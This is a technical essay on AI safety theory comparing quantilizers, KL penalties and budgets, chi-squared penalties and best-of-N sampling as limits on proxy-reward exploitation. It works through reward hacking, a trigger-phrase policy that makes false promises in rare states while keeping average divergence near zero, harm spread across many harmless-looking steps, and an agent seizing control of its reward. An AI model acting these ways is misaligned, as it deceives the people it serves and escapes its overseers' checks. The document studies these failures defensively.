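A limit on KL divergence is a natural alternative to a density-ratio bound. With a neat cutoff, a quantilizer's KL divergence from b is exactly ln(1/q), because every action it takes has a density ratio of 1/q. For q = 0.01, this is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can depart from b in other ways, and the difference is large for rare events.

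Let b cause some event with probability ε, and let the agent cause it with probability p. Grouping the actions into those that cause the event and those that do not can only reduce the divergence, so

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≤ KL(π ‖ b)

The two sides are equal if the agent changes only how often the event happens and otherwise chooses as b would. The largest p that a budget permits is therefore the one at which the left side equals the budget. For ε of one in a million, the left side is very nearly 13.8p − H(p), where 13.8 is the logarithm of a million and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the two outcomes. Setting this equal to ln 100 gives

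p = [4.6 + H(p)] / 13.8

Without H(p), the answer would be one third. H(p) is at most ln 2, so p is at most 38.4%, and the exact solution is 38.1%. An event that the trusted policy causes once in a million decisions can happen in more than a third of the agent's decisions. Under the quantilizer, the same event happens at most once in 10,000 decisions.

The budget permits this because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Making an event a million times more likely adds only 13.8 to the log-ratio, and that increase counts only in decisions where the event happens. A KL budget therefore gives little extra protection against events that are rarer under b. For an event that b causes once in a trillion decisions, the quantilizer's limit falls to one in 10 billion, but the KL budget still permits 18%. Keeping the one-in-a-million event below one in 10,000 would require a KL budget of about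 0.00036 nats, which leaves the agent almost no room to improve on b.

Financial mathematicians compare the same two limits when they ask how large expected losses could be if a forecast were wrong. In *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, Pichler and Schlotter (2018) compare the worst expected loss under a density-ratio bound of 1/q with the worst under a KL budget of ln(1/q). They also prove that a family of divergences never decreases as it runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Every policy within the density-ratio bound is therefore also within the KL budget, but a policy within the budget can exceed the bound.

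A formula in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), a paper on choosing investments, gives the worst expected cost under a KL budget η as the minimum, over positive λ, of

λ ln Σₐ b(a) exp(c(a)/λ) + λη

With a cost of 1 for the event and 0 otherwise, the minimum is again 38%, at λ = 0.075. The same calculation shows that a KL-penalized agent reaches this figure when its proxy reward is 1 for causing the event and β = 1/λ, or about 13.3.

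### A penalty with a bounded reward

A KL penalty with a fixed weight behaves more like a quantilizer than like a KL budget. The exponential formula gives the optimal policy's density ratio as exp(β r(a))/Z. Z is the average of exp(β r) under b, so it is at least exp(β r_min), where r_min is the lowest reward. The ratio is therefore at most exp(βR), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same bound but uses β for the penalty weight. The argument that proved the quantilizer's guarantee then shows that the penalized agent's expected cost is at most exp(βR) times the base's, for every non-negative cost function.

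If βR is ln 100, the density-ratio bound is 100, as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for causing the one-in-a-million event and 0 otherwise. With β = 4.6, the agent causes the event once in 10,000 decisions and uses only 0.00036 nats of divergence. An agent that maximizes the same proxy under a budget of 4.6 nats uses the whole budget and causes the event in 38% of decisions. The results differ because a penalty subtracts from the agent's bounded reward for every nat of divergence, which limits how much divergence is worthwhile, while a budget subtracts nothing up to the limit.

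The table gives the highest probability each rule permits for the event.

| Rule | Base causes it once in a million | Base causes it once in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| KL penalty, βR = ln 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| KL penalty, βR = 10 | 2.2% | 1 in 45 million |
| KL budget, ln 100 nats | 38% | 18% |

The penalty weight β that matches a given KL budget depends on the reward and the base. Developers who adjust β during training to reach a chosen divergence cannot calculate the density-ratio bound before training, because they do not yet know β.

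The bound also grows exponentially with β. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 20 at β = 3 and 22,000 at β = 10. If the rewards span five units, a β of 10 gives exp(50), a 22-digit number that offers no protection in practice. If the proxy reward has no upper limit, there may be no bound at all, and with a heavy-tailed proxy a small divergence can produce an enormous proxy reward.

Two policies with the same density-ratio bound can behave differently. At β = 3, the refund agent with the careless clerk as reference has a bound of 20 and approves 83% of requests. A quantilizer with q = 1/20 has the same bound but approves all of them. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, it must earn at least as much proxy reward as the penalized agent, but here the extra reward comes from paying more false claims. The guarantee limits the worst case for both policies, and the quantilizer comes closer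 to that worst case.

The penalized agent's guarantee also depends on it choosing actions at random. An agent could instead make a similar trade-off by always taking the action with the highest score r(a) + (1/β) ln b(a). Because it takes that action with certainty, the density ratio is 1,000 if b takes the action with probability 0.001. Carey points out that in a continuous action space, where b gives every single action probability zero, such an agent's true reward has no lower limit.

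### Errors in the reward model

The cost bound also applies to mistakes in the proxy, because a squared error is never negative. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on actions drawn from b. For any policy with a density-ratio bound of 100, the mean squared error is at most 100 times larger, so the root-mean-square error is at most ten times larger, or 0.5. So b needs to be a policy that rarely does harm, and the reward model needs to be accurate on its actions. Developers can partly control this accuracy by training the reward model on responses drawn from b.

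In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) sharpen this bound by replacing the largest density ratio with the average ratio under the policy. They also prove that when a comparison policy has average density ratio C and the reward model has root-mean-square error e under b, there are cases in which every method falls short of that policy by at least ¼e√C.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from b and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return an action a only if a is among the N draws, which has probability at most N times b(a). Best-of-N sampling therefore has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If b causes an event once in a million decisions, best-of-100 causes it at most once in 10,000. Best-of-N also earns almost as much proxy reward as the quantilizer. If b's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-100 earns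 0.990 on average and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 earns 0.995.

Unlike a fixed q, N tends to grow as computing becomes cheaper, which weakens the guarantee. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that increasing N first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while the reward model's scores stayed high. Their alternative sets the penalty strength separately from the number of draws, so more computing doesn't weaken the penalty.

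*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the proxy reward gained under a KL penalty. The optimal policy's gain over b is the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions, divided by β. This follows from the exponential formula, because log[π(a)/b(a)] is βr(a) minus a constant, and the constant cancels when the two divergences are added. For the refund agent at β = 3, the divergences are 0.93 and 0.97 nats, and a third of their sum is 0.63, which matches the rise in approvals from 20% to 83%. The same paper finds that best-of-N sampling comes close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence. At least for that method, a density-ratio bound gives up little reward compared with a limit on KL alone.

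### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Even a moderate density ratio can be harmful when the proxy is wrong about a rare action. In an example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, b takes one familiar action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions 5% of the time. One of these is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining actions. Neither rare action appears in the reward model's training data, and the model swaps their values.

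At β = 4.6, the KL-penalized policy takes the worthless rare action and the familiar action 48% of the time each. Its average true reward is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for b. No action is more than ten times as likely as under b, which is well within the bound of 100, but a tenfold increase in an action that b takes 5% of the time is enough to make the policy worse than its reference.

The remedy in that paper is a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, equal to half the average under b of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. This penalty uses the square of the ratio, while KL uses its logarithm. The optimal ratio is β(r(a) − λ), or zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Some action must have a ratio of 1 or less, so no ratio exceeds 1 + βR. At βR = 10, the bound is 11, compared with 22,000 for KL. In the example, a chi-squared penalty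 with β = 4.6 reduces the worthless action to 20% and raises the familiar one to 80%, for an average true reward of 0.40.

A designer could also protect the KL-penalized agent in this example by lowering β. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no weight on the KL penalty works well, because any weight strong enough to prevent the error also rules out too much of the possible improvement. Their training method adds the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so it keeps the usual reference policy and changes only how it penalizes departures from that policy.

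### Repeated decisions

The cost bound applies to whatever the quantilizer treats as one decision. Taylor's example has two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The base picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes the pair jointly draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1.

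Suppose a hidden cost arises only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base picks such a pair one time in 64. The agent that quantilizes each game separately always does, so its expected cost is 64 times the base's. The agent that quantilizes the pair does so one time in eight, so its expected cost is 8 times the base's, the most the bound allows. Quantilizing separately earns more proxy reward, an average of 1.88 versus 1.67, but gives a much weaker guarantee on expected cost.

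For n separate decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ. Keeping it to 100 over 100 decisions requires a q of about 0.955 for each, so the agent can make an action at most 4.7% more likely than it is under b. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once allows larger changes at the steps where they help most, but then the agent has to rank whole plans. The best plans for a long task may also be so rare under b that random sampling almost never produces them.

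A designer can avoid the multiplication by assuming that costs add up. If the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, and each decision's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's, then the total expected cost is also at most 1/q times the base's. In sequential problems, the designer can similarly assume that the hidden cost is a sum over the states the agent visits. The bound then limits how much more often the agent visits each state than b does, and an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

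Taylor gives a deliberately extreme example of how the assumption that costs add up can fail. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base tosses a coin to decide which. A separate computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. A policy could spell out a dangerous program with its trades without ever being more than twice as likely as the base to make any single trade. If costs added up, this policy would be at most twice as costly as the base. But the harm depends on the whole sequence, which the base would produce with probability 2 to the power of minus one million.

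An agent that quantilized each trade by its own profit would be very unlikely to write such a program. Relying on the additive bound alone is dangerous because the bound permits policies that coordinate their actions over time. Harm from many small steps that each look harmless has the same structure, so a guarantee for each step provides little assurance against it.

### Carey's test with human demonstrations

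Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forward without falling, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

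The base distribution came from recorded human play, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey ranked whole attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The published results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

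In all three environments, the reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every case.

Plain imitation, a network trained on all the attempts, was much harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only be a loss.

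The amount of data may explain part of this. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 attempts to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, while these networks imperfectly imitated samples from the base. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevented the exploits that the maximizers found. Only Hopper provides evidence that imitating the attempts ranked highest by a flawed proxy worked better than imitating all of them.

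## Both references applied to the same harmful policies

An optimized reference has no tie to a trusted base, but whether it protects less than a fixed one depends on how the harm varies with the state.

### Harm in every state

Suppose the shop also runs a help desk. Half the customers have a billing question and half need a repair, and the agent can send each one to either department. Sending a customer to the right department earns 1, and sending them to the wrong one earns 0. The agent can also promise a refund that the shop will not pay. Customers from both groups like hearing this, so the false promise always earns a proxy reward of 1.2. The fixed reference is the behaviour of the human staff, who never ask what the customer needs. They choose each department 49.5% of the time and make the false promise the remaining 1%.

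An agent that always makes the promise behaves identically in both states, so its mutual information is zero. It also earns 1.2 in every decision, the most any policy can earn. Always making the promise is therefore the only optimal policy at every β when the reference is optimized. But its divergence from the staff's behaviour is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

With the staff as reference, the exponential formula puts the probability of the promise at 2.6% at β = 2, 5.2% at β = 5 and 13% at β = 10. Under the staff's policy, the promise is 49.5 times less likely than the right department, and its extra 0.2 of reward multiplies its relative odds by exp(0.2β). The two become equally likely near β = 19.5, and at β = 30 the agent makes the promise 89% of the time. If the staff made false promises only once in a million conversations, the two would become equally likely near β = 66.

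The fixed reference therefore delays the harm but does not rule it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes the false promise 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 makes it every time, because the promise fills the top 1% of the staff's distribution. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey gives a reason to expect better of a human base distribution. People may forget to penalize some failures when they write a reward, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Staff who made false promises one time in a hundred would probably have noticed that customers rate such promises highly.

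Starting from the staff's own behaviour does not help an agent that updates its reference. If the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts there with β = 2, the first round gives the promise a probability of 2.6%, the same as under the fixed reference. But the next reference includes that 2.6%, and each further round multiplies the odds of the promise by another factor of 2.6. The probability reaches 56% after five rounds and 99.4% after ten.

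An agent with an optimized reference can choose the harmful action even when the proxy ranks another action higher, because choosing the right department requires information about the customer and making the false promise requires none. The right department earns 1, but at β = 2 this agent makes the promise to every customer if the promise earns more than 0.72. If the promise earns 0.75, an agent with the staff as reference makes it to 1.1% of customers. The agent in Genewein and Braun's simulation used only a compromise action until β was high enough, for the same reason.

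### Harm in one state in a hundred

Another policy copies the staff except when a customer's message contains a certain phrase, as 1% of messages do. It always makes the false promise to those customers. Its divergence from the staff is 6.64 bits for those customers and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.066 bits. Its mutual information is slightly lower, at 0.061 bits, because it is measured against the agent's own average behavior, which includes the extra promises and so makes the promise 2% of the time.

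Both averages are close to zero, so a developer watching either one would see little sign of a problem. If the developer estimated the average from 100 random conversations, there is also a 37% chance that none of them would contain the phrase.

A cap on the divergence in each state would rule out this policy. If the cap is the same 0.066 bits, the agent can make the promise to at most 5.3% of the customers who use the phrase, instead of all of them. A looser cap of 1 bit permits 28%, because a KL cap protects poorly against events that are rare under the base policy. A density-ratio bound of 10 in each state permits 10%.

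Such a cap works only with a fixed reference. Suppose a designer instead caps each state's divergence from the agent's own average at 1 bit. An agent that always makes the promise to customers who use the phrase then violates the cap unless it makes the promise at least half the time overall. It can therefore comply by making the promise to about half of all its customers, which is far more harmful than the policy the cap was meant to stop.

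With a fixed reference and a constant penalty weight, the agent still solves each state separately, so a state's rarity does not weaken the penalty there, as it can under a cap on average divergence. If the promise earns 1.2 from customers who use the phrase and nothing from anyone else, an agent penalized for departing from the staff's behavior makes it to 2.6% of those customers at β = 2, whether they are one in a hundred or one in a million. The danger comes when developers adjust β to reach a target average divergence, because the common states then largely determine β and nobody has chosen how much protection the rare state gets.

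In this version of the problem, the optimized reference protects better than the fixed one. By the test for dropped actions, the optimal agent with the optimized reference does not make the false promise until β reaches about 19.6. At β = 15, it makes no false promises, while the agent with the staff as reference makes them to 29% of the customers who use the phrase. The mutual-information penalty removes this harmful action, as it removed the emergency stop, because the action earns reward only in a rare state.

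This protection holds only if the harmful action earns little in other situations. At β = 2, if the promise also earns more than about 0.71 from customers who do not use the phrase, the agent makes it to everyone. An optimized reference therefore suppresses exploits that work only in unusual circumstances and favours exploits that work everywhere.

### Safe behaviour that depends on the prompt

Good behaviour often varies with the state, and a mutual-information penalty discourages this variation even when the trusted policy behaves the same way. The penalty can be large. Suppose a trusted model correctly answers eight equally likely prompts, each with a different right answer. An agent that copies this model has zero KL divergence from it, but the mutual information between the agent's prompts and answers is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

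If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent with the trusted model as reference answers correctly at every β, even at β = 0. With an optimized reference, the probability of a right answer is exp(β)/(exp(β) + 7), which is 51% at β = 2, 74% at β = 3 and 95% at β = 5. If a stock reply that earns 0.3 on every prompt is also available, the optimal agent with the optimized reference gives that reply every time at β = 2. With 1,024 prompts instead of eight, a stock reply that earns 0.004 is enough for this to happen.

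Refusals have the same problem. A model that refuses the 1% of requests that are dangerous and answers the rest has at least 0.08 bits of mutual information.

The table gives each policy's divergence in bits.

| Policy | Mutual information | Average KL from the fixed reference | Largest KL in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise to every customer | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| False promise to 1% of customers | 0.061 | 0.066 | 6.64 |
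| Eight right answers, as the trusted model gives them | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Any cap on mutual information loose enough to permit the eight right answers also permits both harmful policies. Only the largest divergence in any single state clearly separates the harmless policy from the two harmful ones.

### Quantilizers and optimizers with a short output

Some critics argue that a quantilizer, too, only limits information. They say a quantilizer with top fraction q performs like an ordinary optimizer whose output is at most log₂(1/q) bits long, give or take a constant. This limit is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. If the two are equivalent, quantilization adds nothing to the older idea of confining a powerful optimizer to a narrow output channel.

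The first half of the argument is that a quantilizer with a small enough q does at least as well as an n-bit optimizer, which picks the best strategy that n bits can describe. Assume a generic base distribution, such as the output of a computer running random programs, in which any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least 2 to the power −(n + c), for some constant c. If q is no larger than that probability, the top fraction q of the distribution contains only strategies at least as good as the optimizer's.

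For the second half, a pseudo-random generator produces a numbered list of strategies drawn from the base. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top fraction q, so the chance that none appears in the first 5/q entries is less than 1%. Writing down the position of the first such strategy takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few more for safety and a fixed number to describe the generator. An optimizer with that many bits can specify this strategy, so the best strategy it can specify is at least as good.

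Both halves compare how much proxy reward the two agents earn. Neither covers harm that the proxy leaves out, which is the harm that the cost bound for quantilizers concerns. The bound also depends on the base having a low expected cost, which the argument never uses.

A robot that makes coffee shows the difference. If the base is random motor commands, the robot nearly always twitches on the floor, so a quantilizer needs an extremely small q to get any coffee. The limit on its expected cost is the base's expected cost divided by q, which is then too high to matter. If the base is instead people steering the robot with a joystick, who succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 makes coffee every time, and any accident is at most four times as likely as with the people. This quantilizer can still be described as adding two bits of selection, but its safety comes from selecting among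 actions people would take.

The number of bits alone doesn't determine how safe an optimizer is. Seven bits are enough to pick one strategy from a list of 128. If someone draws a fresh list from a trusted base for every decision, this is best-of-128 sampling. An event that the base causes once in a million decisions then happens at most 128 times in a million. If they instead draw the list once and keep it, the chance that it contains the event is at most about 1 in 7,800, but if it does, the agent may cause the event in every decision. If the list doesn't come from a trusted source, nothing limits the harm.

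In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) accepts that the base's outputs should be unlikely to lead to disaster, but objects that quantilizing a generative model still gains little. He argues that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The cost bound supports part of this, but power and danger need not rise together. In the example based on Carey's guarantee, true reward was best protected at q = 0.1. Moderate selection helps there because the base has a low hidden cost, which again depends on trust in the base rather than on counting bits.

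### The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

A second line of work explains the KL penalty as protection against errors in the reward. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then lowers the rewards of the actions the agent favours. The adversary's own penalty for these changes grows exponentially with their size.

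Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned this into a guarantee about a definite set of rewards. Let Δ(a,s) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, so that a negative value means that the proxy understates it. The guarantee covers every error that satisfies, in each state,

Σₐ b(a|s) exp(β Δ(a,s)) ≤ 1

A short argument shows why this set is the right one. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so in any state

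log Σₐ b(a|s) exp(β Δ(a,s)) ≥ Σₐ π(a|s) [β Δ(a,s) − log(π(a|s)/b(a|s))]

The left side is zero or less for every error in the set. Rearranging gives

Σₐ π(a|s) Δ(a,s) ≤ (1/β) KL(π(·|s) ‖ b(·|s))

The agent's expected loss from errors in the proxy is therefore at most the penalty, so its expected true reward is at least the value of the penalized objective. Both bounds hold with equality for the worst error in the set, Δ(a,s) = (1/β) log[π(a|s)/b(a|s)]. This error lowers an action's reward more when the agent has raised that action's probability further above the base's.

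At the help desk with β = 2, the penalized objective is 0.725. The worst error lowers the value of the false promise by 0.475 and that of the right department by 0.275, and raises that of the wrong department by 0.725, so every action is worth exactly 0.725. Ortega and Lee proved that, at the optimum, the adversary's best changes always leave the agent indifferent among its actions, as in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

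The set is narrower than it may look, because the condition averages over the base's actions, so a proxy that overstates some rewards must understate others to meet it. Suppose the false promise is really worth −1 and the proxy is right about everything else. The proxy then overstates the promise's reward by 2.2 with no offsetting understatement, and the left side of the condition is 1.80. The same argument still gives a guarantee, reduced by (1/β) log 1.80, or about 0.30. It guarantees the agent a true reward of at least 0.43, and the actual value is 0.83.

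Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in a grid world where an agent gains 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell beside the pill, the worst-case change lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises it for moving toward the water. With a weak penalty, the agent heads almost straight for the pill but withstands only small changes of this kind. Strengthening the penalty lets it withstand larger ones but lowers its guaranteed reward.

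The reference also affects how to interpret the robustness guarantee. A bonus for randomness and a KL penalty to a uniform reference lead to the same policy, since the two objectives differ only by a constant. Earlier work started from the bonus and concluded that such a policy is robust only to rewards that turn out higher than expected. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the constant causes this odd result. With the KL penalty, the same policy is robust to decreases in reward for the actions it favours, and a stronger penalty makes it more robust.

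### When the reference moves

If we replace b with the agent's own marginal policy p, the algebra still holds, but the guarantee covers a different set of reward errors. When the agent always makes the false promise, p gives that promise probability 1, so the condition for that action becomes exp(βΔ) ≤ 1. The guarantee then holds only if the reward does not overstate the promise's value. The agent's objective value is 1.2, but it earns −1 if the promise is really worth −1.

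This failure extends to every error that is the same in all states. If Δ depends only on the action, the condition implies that the agent's expected loss, Σₐ p(a) Δ(a), is zero or less. Such errors therefore cannot hurt the agent on average if they are in the set, and the penalty provides no margin against those outside it, so an optimized reference protects only against errors that vary with the state.

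With a fixed reference that ignores the state, the average KL splits into I(S;A) and KL(p ‖ b). The term (1/β) I(S;A) is the margin against errors that differ between states, and (1/β) KL(p ‖ b) is the margin against errors common to all states, such as a reward model overrating flattery by the same amount on every prompt. Optimizing the reference removes the second margin.

Even a method that starts from the adversarial argument can lose this protection. *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Ortega, 2024), an unfinished draft, cites protection against adversarial changes in reward as a reason to keep β moderate. But sampling from the optimal policy becomes slow when good responses are rare, so the method moves in small steps. Each step samples at an inverse temperature much smaller than β, fine-tunes the model on the accepted samples, and uses the fine-tuned model as the next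 reference. Training stops once every sample in a step would also pass an acceptance test at the original β.

At the help desk with β = 5, the right department passes that test 37% of the time and the false promise always passes. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted samples' distribution exactly, each round uses 100 samples, and the small inverse temperature is 0.1, training is very unlikely to stop before the promise makes up 90% of the agent's behaviour. A KL penalty to the original staff at the same β keeps the promise at 5.2%. The stopping test measures only how close the samples come to the best proxy reward, not the distance from the first reference.

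### A test with language models

The adversarial guarantee holds only if the proxy's errors lie in the permitted set, and real reward models may make larger errors. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applied the KL version to a language model that produced 128 responses per prompt. The method chose one of these at random, with probabilities from the exponential formula. The paper compared this method with plain best-of-N sampling, using a separate, stronger reward model to determine which response was better.

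On 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the KL method beat best-of-N between 5% and 28% of the time, depending on which of five reward models served as the proxy. With three of the five, it did worse than picking one of the 128 responses without using the reward. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the actual errors may have fallen outside the permitted set, but they did not measure this.

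Other features of the test may explain more of the result. The 128 responses were drawn from the reference model, so weighting them by that model's probabilities counted those probabilities twice. Ichihara and colleagues found that the model gives short responses higher probability, so this weighting favours brevity over quality. In 11 of 15 settings, tuning also selected the strongest penalty they tried, which leaves the reward little influence on the choice. The poor scores are therefore better evidence about this way of applying the penalty than about the guarantee. They also show that a reference can be a poor guide to quality even when developers fix it in advance.

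An adversary can also start from beliefs about the reward instead of from a reference policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each uncertain reward with a pessimistic value,

−(1/κ) log E[exp(−κ r)]

where the average runs over what the designer believes the reward might be, and a larger κ means more pessimism. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* treats κ and the weight on the policy's KL penalty as separate choices, since one concerns doubts about the reward and the other concerns departures from the reference.

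Suppose the designer believes that the false promise is worth 1.2 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. The average is 0.98, but with κ = 2 the pessimistic value is only 0.10. An agent with an optimized reference and β = 2 then never makes the promise. The design still requires trust, but in the designer's beliefs instead of the base policy. A designer who never suspected the promise would assign it 1.2 with certainty and get no protection.

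### Information about the state and information about the environment

The mutual information I(S;A) measures only how much an agent's actions vary with the current state, so a value of zero does not mean that the agent knows little about its surroundings. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies a different quantity, which is how much an observer learns about the environment from being told which policy is optimal in it.

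In their setting, an environment is defined by the probabilities of moving to each state after each action in each state. The observer knows the reward, which depends only on the state, but initially has no idea which environment is real. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in a given state. Swapping the labels of actions within a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are too rare to affect the result. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, or n log₂ m bits.

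With eight states and eight actions, an optimal policy gives the observer 24 bits about the environment, while I(S;A) can never exceed 3 bits. Even a policy that takes the same action in all eight states gives the observer 24 bits, because it is optimal in as small a share of environments as any other policy, but its I(S;A) is zero. Harwood and colleagues prove the result about the observer's information only for policies that are exactly optimal, never randomize and have no memory.

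A mutual-information penalty therefore does not limit how much knowledge of the environment goes into choosing a policy. The agent that makes the same false promise to every customer may have needed long experience with customers to learn that the promise pleases them all.

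## Proofs and tests of how a fixed reference fails

The guarantees for a fixed reference assume a trusted policy b. Developers seldom have such a policy in a form they can compute. Instead, they have a record of what trusted people did and a model trained to predict it, so the penalty measures divergence from the model rather than from the trusted people's actual policy.

### When the reference is an imitation

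Suppose the help-desk staff never make false promises, and a model trained on their records makes one 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as they do. The KL divergence of the staff's policy from the model's is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model predicts the staff very well by the usual measure. An agent that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes does what they never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to prove that a small divergence from an imitator puts no limit on divergence from the people it imitates.

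The gap arises because the two divergences run in opposite directions. Training by prediction penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something people did, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something they never did. The penalty on the agent averages over the agent's own actions, and a high proxy reward can lead the agent to the actions that people never took but the model gives a little probability. With this model as the reference, the help-desk agent makes false promises as often as it did when staff made them 1% of the time, even though in this case no staff member has ever made one.

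### Why more demonstrations barely help

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal imitator, more data closes the gap extremely slowly in situations without precedent. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. It gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in, and uses them to average the programs' predictions. The agent maximizes a proxy reward between 0 and 1 over its whole future, with a cap on its total KL divergence from the imitator over that future.

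Let E be an event that has not happened yet and that a short program can recognize. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and write a second one that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on computes and follows a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ:

Δ = K(E) + K(proxy reward) + K(target) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, the target is the reward the new policy must reach, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for the policy. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change that ratio.

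When E happens, programs that switch to maximizing the proxy hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. This keeps the KL divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the imitator to at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, programs that switch hold about a millionth of the imitator's weight, and an agent with a KL limit of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, can switch completely. This can happen even if the people never behaved this way, because the imitator has no data on them in this situation and the behaviour is too simple for it to rule out.

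The agent can also save its budget by copying the imitator until E happens. It can then incur the penalty for switching once and maximize the proxy from then on.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More data matter only because they use up simple events, so the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step T for the first time is an unprecedented event, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple milestone ahead. Such a distant milestone matters only if the agent is still running when it arrives, and the practical worry is about more ordinary new events. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving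 cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem has limited reach because Solomonoff induction cannot be computed and Cohen and colleagues assume, without proving it, that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. It might be dangerous, for example, because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the process that assigns it. A fixed penalty weight also does better than a budget here. If lifetime reward is between 0 and 1, a 20-bit (13.9-nat) switch cannot gain more reward than it loses to the penalty unless β is above 13.9. But if rewards add up over a long life without rescaling, a one-time penalty for 13.9 nats soon becomes small compared with the total reward.

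Replacing KL with a stricter divergence would not remove the problem. The inequality in the proof holds for each course of action, not just on average, so the reward-maximizing policy also satisfies a density-ratio bound of 2^Δ. With Δ at 20, the cost bound for a quantilizer with q of one in a million permits this policy. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities and ignores their ratios, does worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation distance is capped, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

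### A teacher that stops talking

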